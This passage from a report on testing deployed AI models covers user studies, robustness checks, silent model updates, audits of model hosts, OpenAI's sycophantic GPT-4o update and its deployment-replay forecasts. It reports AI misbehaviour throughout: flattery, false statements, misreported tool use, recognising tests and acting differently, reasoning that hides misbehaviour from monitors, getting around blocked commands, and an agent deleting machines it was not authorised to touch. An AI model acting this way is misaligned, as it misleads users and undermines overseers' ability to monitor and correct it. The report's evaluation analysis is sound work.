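Accuracy fell partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised seeking emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

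Accuracy also dropped after the models had made a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. A model answering directly could name more and so have more chances of a match. The level-of-care question allowed only one answer, and the gap there was smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to act out a script. Someone who is ill might describe the symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because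 they are frightened. All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

Two cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. One used 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

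The other test replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. The researchers told it to act as someone with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. They also behaved too much alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. How well they did on a scenario was only weakly related to how well people did when choosing a level of care, and not related at all when naming conditions. A developer therefore could not have used the simulation even to identify the scenarios people would find hard. But this was one simple simulator, and one built from records of real conversations might do better.

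People also adapt their questions and expectations as they get used to a model, a point made in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, an evaluation framework written mostly by Google staff (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). A test that matched users' questions in the first month may therefore no longer match them in the second year.

### The same question asked sixteen times

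Even if testers choose the right questions, most tests score each one on a single try, while users ask similar things repeatedly in slightly different words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how models handle such variation, using 136 simple questions with three variants of each. Some ask, for example, how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour certain letters in a neon sign are. At least three of four people solved the original version of each question without tools, typically in about a minute.

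The Google researchers gave the questions to 18 models. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer each of the four versions correctly four times, or 16 times in a row, the average for those five fell to 86%. The weakest model fell from 69% to 19%.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been spread randomly, it would have got all 16 tries right for about 70% of the questions, since 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. It did so for 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Repeating the same prompt tells a tester little about faults like these on other prompts, but rewording it can expose them. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake on a set of four versions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. A test containing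 one of the four, picked at random, would miss such a fault three times out of four.

A fault can be specific to one version of a puzzle. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries.

These figures aren't forecasts of failure rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several models had already got wrong, and 58% of the prompts included an image. Misreading images caused about three-quarters of the wrong answers, so a text-only product would probably do better. The drop from one try to 16 is more informative than either score alone, because it shows how much a small error rate matters to a business that needs a task done correctly every time.

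The results also depended on how long each model could reason before answering, which the deployer can often set. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 80.5% of the questions correctly on all 16 tries at high effort and 63.1% at low effort. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. A customer who picks the low setting to save money will not get the performance reported for high effort. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which the next section discusses.

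### What a company adds to the model

Kelly and colleagues tested the models with no added instructions and no tools, which few products do. A clinic that sets up the dental-booking assistant from earlier in this report would add several things:

- A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, such as "never quote a price". The clinic may write it long after the developer's tests have ended.
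- *Tools* let the model act on other software, for instance by searching and changing the appointment calendar. A test without the calendar cannot reveal that the assistant double-books patients.
- *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as the clinic's past chats. It can affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained a small Llama model briefly on computer code and found a detectable change in how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia.
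- *Routing* means choosing which model answers each request. A service may send easy questions to a cheaper model, or switch to a fallback model when the main one is overloaded or a safety filter flags the request.

A correct test result can be misleading if the product routes some requests to a fallback model. Suppose the main model fails on 2% of requests and the fallback on 12%. If the fallback handles one request in ten, the product fails on 3% of requests, 1.5 times the main model's published rate.

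Any of these parts can change after release while the product keeps its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects what users see without any public notice linking it to a version and date. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, and the system behind that name went through ten releases in that time. DeepSeek recorded these in its release notes, so a careful customer could have kept up. But an application that requested "deepseek-chat" could get a different model from the one the application's builders had tested.

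### Can an outsider tell which model is running?

Abraham and Bucknall looked at what nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) publish about the models they serve. They checked whether an outsider could identify the exact version described in a safety report and confirm that customers were getting it.

| What the developer offers | Developers, out of nine |
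|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions in its API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Terms of service that leave outsiders free to run benchmarks | 3 |
| A list of which version each short name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety report naming the exact version tested, which customers can request | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the version served is the one tested | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers using the API can request a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the report doesn't say which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its scores to the released model, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company tested the final released version. But some of the report's results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including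 ones without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but they don't describe the product on sale.

People who use a chatbot on a website know even less than API customers. Seven of the nine developers run both an API and a chatbot, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot is using at a given time.

The study measures what developers disclose, so it doesn't show that any of them secretly swapped a model. A company that never changes anything could still score zero on the last row. One person did the scoring, although a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The count of three developers that permit benchmarking depends on a strict reading of the terms of service. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, but five others only bar customers from using the service to build competing products, a rule that a developer could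 stretch to cover a critical test.

Hosting companies can keep better records. Replicate, for example, labels every version with a code calculated from its contents, and customers can keep requesting an old version by its code. That would protect a customer from an accidental change, although the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version requested. Abraham and Bucknall want rules that specify which changes developers must disclose or retest.

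### Testing copies of open-weight models

Many companies, usually called *hosts*, sell access to models whose weights the developer has published. A host can save money by *quantizing* the weights, which means storing the numbers less precisely, or by using a cheaper model for some requests without telling customers. Because the weights are public, anyone can run the original model and compare it with the host's version.

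Gao and colleagues compare responses to the same prompts from the original model and from the host. Two responses from the same model rarely match exactly because language models vary their wording, so the test measures how many characters agree, position by position, within each set of responses and between the two sets. Suppose two responses from the original agree on 30% of characters on average, as do two from the host, but a response from the original and one from the host agree on only 22%. The difference score is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22, or 0.16. If the host were running the original, the score would be close to zero. The researchers repeatedly compare the original with itself to find out how large a score could arise by chance.

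In simulations, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time with about ten responses to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 copies of Meta's Llama models from nine hosts, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the copies differed from the originals. Perplexity's copy of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose copies all passed. According to the paper, however, Together did not know about the study before its release.

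A failed test doesn't prove that a copy is worse. On coding problems, the difference score was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. A failed test also doesn't prove that the host swapped the model, because a hidden system prompt changes the wording too. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for hidden prompts by comparing the length of each request with the length the host reported. Five of nine third-party services reported extra text that the researchers hadn't sent. All five failed Gao's test, and four also failed a second test, described in *DiFR* (2025). The second test ranks one response from the host among about 100 from the original model by how likely the original is to produce each. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

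*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a newer method that tries to distinguish honest changes in a host's settings from cheating by substituting another model. A host's settings tend to shift all its responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that look odd. The auditor uses the original model to calculate how improbable each response's wording is, adjusts for the overall shift, and counts the responses that still stand out.

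The company simulated a host that used another model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, its method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, while wrongly flagging an honest host at most 7% of the time. After the company set the thresholds of the two older tests to tolerate the same honest variation, those tests detected none of the substitutions in the main comparison. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

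Outsiders can't run a closed model themselves, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell models such as GPT-5 to people who can't easily buy them directly. It found widespread differences in behaviour, and signs that some were selling a different model from the one they advertised.

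### Moonshot's checks on Kimi hosts

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. After users complained that Kimi worked badly on other companies' services, it began testing those companies itself. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool when it should, and whether the call has the right format for other software to read. These are some of the results for one Kimi model in November 2025:

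| Service | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | About 84% between repeated runs | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

Moonshot accepts 80% agreement because repeated runs of its own service agree only slightly more often than that. It competes with the hosts it grades, which is a reason for caution. But it has published half of the test requests, so a host that disputes its grade can run those itself.

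Gaps like these can arise without dishonesty. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the same Kimi model on vLLM, a popular free program for serving models. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 successful tool calls from the 4,000 requests, but vLLM produced 218. The main cause was that the prompts lacked the final marker that signals the model's turn to reply. Without it, the model often continued the user's text. vLLM had dropped the setting that adds the marker because, for security, it passes on only settings that a model's files explicitly list.

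Fixing this and two smaller formatting problems raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with an extra program that limits the model to the permitted tools. The service's perfect score for format therefore measures the model and that program together, while someone who downloads the weights gets only the model.

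Moonshot has since widened its checks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a large share of the odd results came from hosts using the wrong settings for how randomly the model picks words. The new version checks those settings first, then image reading, long answers and coding. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find errors before customers do. The full set takes about 15 hours on two large servers, which is manageable for a host but too much for most customers.

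### An update that users liked

GPT-4o's problems arose in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own consumer product, and were not caused by missing data or a careless host. OpenAI updated the model there on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's responses were harmfully sycophantic: they flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

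The update had passed its tests. Results looked good in OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run a model on stored prompts before anyone uses it, and in its *A/B tests*, which compare how some users respond to the new version with how others respond to the old one. Unlike most of the tests described so far, the A/B tests involved real users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly "off". But according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told testers to concentrate on tone and style and had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. The company decided to launch because the A/B results were good.

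OpenAI later admitted that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior" (quoted in *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*) and that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. Users may well rate a conversation highly when the model enthusiastically supports their bad idea, so OpenAI could have read every conversation in those tests and still missed the problem if it judged them by whether users were pleased.

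Averaging users' ratings makes this worse because it can obscure harm to a small share of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had encouraged one in 1,000 of them to do something dangerous, that would have been 500,000 people a week, but the average rating could still have risen because the rest enjoyed the friendlier tone.

OpenAI had also trained the model partly on the same kind of signal. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic, an effect that testing each change separately would not have found. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had put too much weight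 on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI then promised several changes. *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report* lists them:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the numerical results were good.
- Some users could try new versions in an optional "alpha" phase before release.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
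- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.

The first change most directly addresses what happened, since the testers had noticed something and the company overruled them. But a vague sense that a model is "off" will sometimes be wrong and delay a good update. The alpha phase will help only if OpenAI asks its volunteers something other than whether they like the model. People who enjoyed the flattery in an A/B test would probably enjoy it in an alpha test too, so someone other than the user also needs to judge whether the advice was good.

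## Can replaying old conversations predict how a new model will behave?

OpenAI's stored test prompts missed the flattery in its April 2025 update because nobody had written prompts that tested for it. In June 2026 the company described a method it calls *deployment simulation*. An unreleased model writes the next reply in ordinary conversations that people had with the current model, and OpenAI counts how often that reply is bad. The fullest account is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the company.

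### How a replay works

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, read the answer, and then asked about the cancellation fee. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI could keep everything up to the question about the fee, delete what GPT-5.2 said next, and have GPT-5.4 answer. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed account details and other identifying information.
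2. Cut each conversation off just after the chosen message.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
4. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
5. Add anything new to the list, then freeze the instructions for the graders, which are models that check each reply for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
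6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how a person would react to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

Freezing the graders stops the team from adjusting a definition once it has seen the results. It also means the team is forecasting how many replies will be flagged, which may differ from how many are bad. If a grader wrongly flags ten harmless replies in every 100,000, both before and after release, the team will forecast a rate of ten per 100,000 for a behaviour that never happens, and the rate measured after release will match the forecast exactly.

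Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model didn't finish. The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. These four releases give three forecasts, because each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models came out, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at how that model had behaved in real use.

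### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

To find out before a launch what will get worse, OpenAI usually tests the new model on *challenging prompts*, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These cover nine of the content categories, which makes 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

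Extremism accounts for part of the gap. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in this category, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the prompts predicted no change and the team counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and the challenging prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine, both close to chance.

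A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it would be more useful to know how far to trust the simulation when it forecasts a large change. In the rates Williams and colleagues published for these nine categories, the simulation forecast 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 and got the direction right for ten. In another forecast, just short of that cut-off, it predicted that the rate of sexual content would fall by a third with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

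The simulation predicted the direction of changes more reliably than their size. GPT-5.2 gave about 80% fewer unsafe replies about self-harm than its predecessor in the simulation, but about 10% fewer in actual use.

### How close the predicted rates were

OpenAI measures accuracy by *multiplicative error*, which is how many times too high or too low a forecast was. If graders flag 10 replies in 100,000 after release, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2x. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5x. Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for three releases), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100.

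A forecaster could get close to the 0.91 correlation without simulating anything, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with what happened of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5x for both methods.

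The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, in flags per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | GPT-5.2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339 | 247 | 244 |
| Misreporting what its tools did | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92 | 110 | 89 |
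| Hate | 25 | 39 | 18 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 23 | 18 | 45 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 11 | 32 | 13 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35 | 11 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would predict behaviour more accurately than last period's rates, but their test did not support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The scoring gives most weight to large errors on common behaviours, so three behaviours largely decided the result. The simulation did far better on misreporting tools, and far worse on false statements and calculator hacking.

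The team attributes this to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which makes last period's rate a hard prediction to improve on. The simulation was closer than last period's rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. This is a fair defence, because a developer tests a new model to find out what has changed, but it relies on grouping the behaviours after the results were known.

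The simulation's largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

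The forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the actual rate. This error may matter more to users, because emotional reliance is the behaviour on the list that most resembles what went wrong with GPT-4o.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal problems nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 release. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period. The team acknowledges that this evidence is limited, since it is a single success, achieved after the fact, on a fairly common behaviour.

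For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. Its search of roughly 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. This conclusion depends on the team's assumption that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

Like any random sample, replays usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, so a developer still needs deliberately chosen prompts to look for anything rarer.

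### Corrections after the results were in

The GPT-5.4 study is more trustworthy than most company research because the team registered its forecasts and tests on a public site. The registration also lets readers see what changed later.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, they found two mistakes that had made the simulation seem better by comparison. A programming error had made the challenging-prompt estimates worse than they should have been. The team had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous period's rate look like a worse predictor than it was.

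| Forecasts | Closer than last period's rate | p-value | Closer than challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after changes to the replay | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an advantage at least that large if neither method were better. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as significant, and the p-value for the final comparison with challenging prompts falls just below that threshold. Williams and colleagues caution against calling that result confirmatory, because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. The 6 March forecasts, the only ones made before the launch, did not significantly beat either alternative. So the evidence that replays predict rates better than challenging prompts do is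 suggestive, and there is no evidence yet that replays beat last period's rates overall.

### Imperfect replays and changed conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. The team could separate these causes after release by replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations.

Suppose graders flag 10 replies per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, 20 when it answers its own users' conversations in a replay, and 60 when it answers those users in the live product. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of two and the imperfect replay for a factor of three, so the prediction from old conversations is too low by a factor of six. The two errors can also partly cancel, if one makes the prediction too low and the other makes it too high.

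For GPT-5.4, the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5x instead of 21x. The team suspects the main problem was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

A developer can work on the quality of its replays before a launch by replaying the old model on that model's own conversations, comparing the result with what the model really did, and looking for the cause of any difference. It can't run a similar check on how conversations will change, because the new ones haven't happened yet.

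Conversations also changed little in this study, which covered four models released within about seven months in the same product. If a new model could manage people's bank accounts, last month's chats would contain few requests to move money. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks, so shifts in what people asked may not explain all of this variation. The team had sampled from long periods to get a broad mix of conversations, but it now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

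### Can the model tell that it is in a replay?

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and if a model behaves well only during tests, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Replays should reduce this problem because everything before the final reply comes from a real person's conversation.

To check, the team showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations in which another copy of GPT-5.2 had replied, and asked whether each was real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replays as tests. The rate was 98.9% to 100% for standard tests, which included coding problems, mathematics questions and attempts to tempt a model into cheating.

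GPT-5.2 could easily spot the standard tests, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it 0.12% of the time in real conversations and 0.08% in replays, compared with 62% in tests for scheming and 76% in tests for cheating. Other models read this reasoning and judged that it influenced GPT-5.2's decisions far more often in those tests than in replays. Test recognition does not seem to have distorted the forecasts much for ordinary chat with this model.

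### Replaying coding agents

Chat is relatively easy to replay because the reply is mostly text. A coding agent is harder to replay because it reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, and its next action depends on the results. Rebuilding all of those systems as they were at the time is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

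OpenAI's solution was to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this *tool simulator* writes a plausible result. The team tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- a record of the original task, so that it can return the same result when the new model runs the same command
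- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services, so that it can look things up without changing anything

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help. Random guessing would give 50%.

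That shows the simulated results looked right to GPT-5.4, but they could still be wrong. For example, a simulator could invent a believable error message for a command that would really have deleted a database. A better check is to compare misbehaviour rates in simulation with those in real use. The rates were similar when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks. The record of the original task helps less when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a good forecast.

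### What later system cards did with the method

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a *system card*, with each major model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out in April, before OpenAI had published its validation study. It included forecasts from replays but called the method "still experimental" and warned of "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI also used the tool simulator on employees' coding tasks and found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways.

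OpenAI was more confident by July, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of conversations. This comparison is sensible because any flaw that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and other content categories would not change significantly. Its significance threshold allowed up to a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm per category, and it did not adjust for testing many categories, so one of these changes could easily be noise.

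OpenAI also measured the quality of its replays by running GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance.

OpenAI did not report in the GPT-5.6 card whether its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 had been accurate. It had changed its pipeline so much since April that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. In the April card, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, while in the July card it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July replays showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of that drop probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

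OpenAI could roughly check the replay predictions for its employees' coding tasks. The replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use of the model, it saw increases of a similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. The replays were not fully independent of this monitoring, since some replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

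OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 employee coding tasks. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously.

Astra seemed to notice the replay more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which a mix of models had carried out. The team had found a close match between replays and real use in chats with GPT-5.2, but that match didn't hold here. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

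The other is that the graders looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The graders could therefore have missed some misbehaviour that they would have flagged in earlier models. But Astra also did better on tests of its actions alone. It never tried to get around a blocked command in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably at least partly real.

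In July, the GPT-5.6 card gave forecasts for ChatGPT in its sections on disallowed content and alignment. The same sections of the Astra card have no such forecasts and don't report how the July ones turned out. Of its main releases from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has published a detailed comparison of forecast and real rates only for GPT-5.4. These missing comparisons matter more than any single error, because the method's main advantage over other tests is that anyone can check its forecasts afterward.

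### The conversations OpenAI left out

All the ChatGPT results come from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, all API use, Codex, employees' chats and Temporary Chats (which users can choose for a single conversation). For technical reasons, they excluded any conversation with an attached file too.

The post-release measurement used the same filter, so the real rates covered only consenting consumers who had not attached a file. A forecast could match those rates and still be wrong about the rest of the traffic, which nobody checked.

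Suppose the visible conversations make up 40% of a model's use, and the simulation correctly predicts 20 bad replies per 100,000 in them. If the hidden 60% has 100 per 100,000, the overall rate is 68 per 100,000, or 3.4 times the forecast. The published check would still find no error, because it covers only the visible conversations. The 40% is hypothetical, since OpenAI doesn't say what share of its traffic it excluded.

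The rates probably differ. API customers add their own system prompts and tools. An insurer's staff may ask about long claim files, which give the model many more chances to misstate a fact than a recipe request does. People may also choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, in which case the replays would contain too few conversations about self-harm or abuse.

The experiments with coding agents don't fill this gap. OpenAI could replay its employees' tasks because, as both developer and deployer, it had the conversations, the code and the surrounding systems. It rarely has all three for a customer's tasks. OpenAI describes the Astra results as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

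Someone other than the developer could run this method. A bank that keeps its own logs could replay them with a new model and report only the rates, even if its contract bars the developer from retaining the data. The bank would need access to the model before release, the developer's graders, and a record of its tools' past results. The graders for deception also read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not give to customers.

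## What can testers do without access to usage logs?

Few testers can get a bank to replay its logs for them. Testers who have no logs, such as most outside auditors and the developers of open-weight models, can replay published conversations, measure the worst that anyone could do with a model, or extrapolate from a small test to failures too rare to appear in it. Each method requires them to assume something about the users they can't see.

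### Replaying public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of one million chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers collected them by offering free access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Users explicitly agreed to let the researchers record their chats and publish them without identifying details. Anyone can replay these chats with a newer model, as OpenAI does with its private ones.

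There were good reasons to expect poor forecasts. Volunteers' chats may leave out sensitive subjects, and chatbot use has changed since 2023. The conversations are also short. In the sample OpenAI used, about two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

OpenAI could check the forecasts because it also has private traffic. Its researchers sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had recent OpenAI models rewrite the final reply, and compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate in ChatGPT. They published two accounts in June 2026. Williams and colleagues included three models in their paper on replays. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a blog post by two members of the same team (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two older models.

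| | Paper by Williams and colleagues | Blog post by Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error, all categories | 2.44x | Not given |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour such as deception | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1x | 4.0x |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

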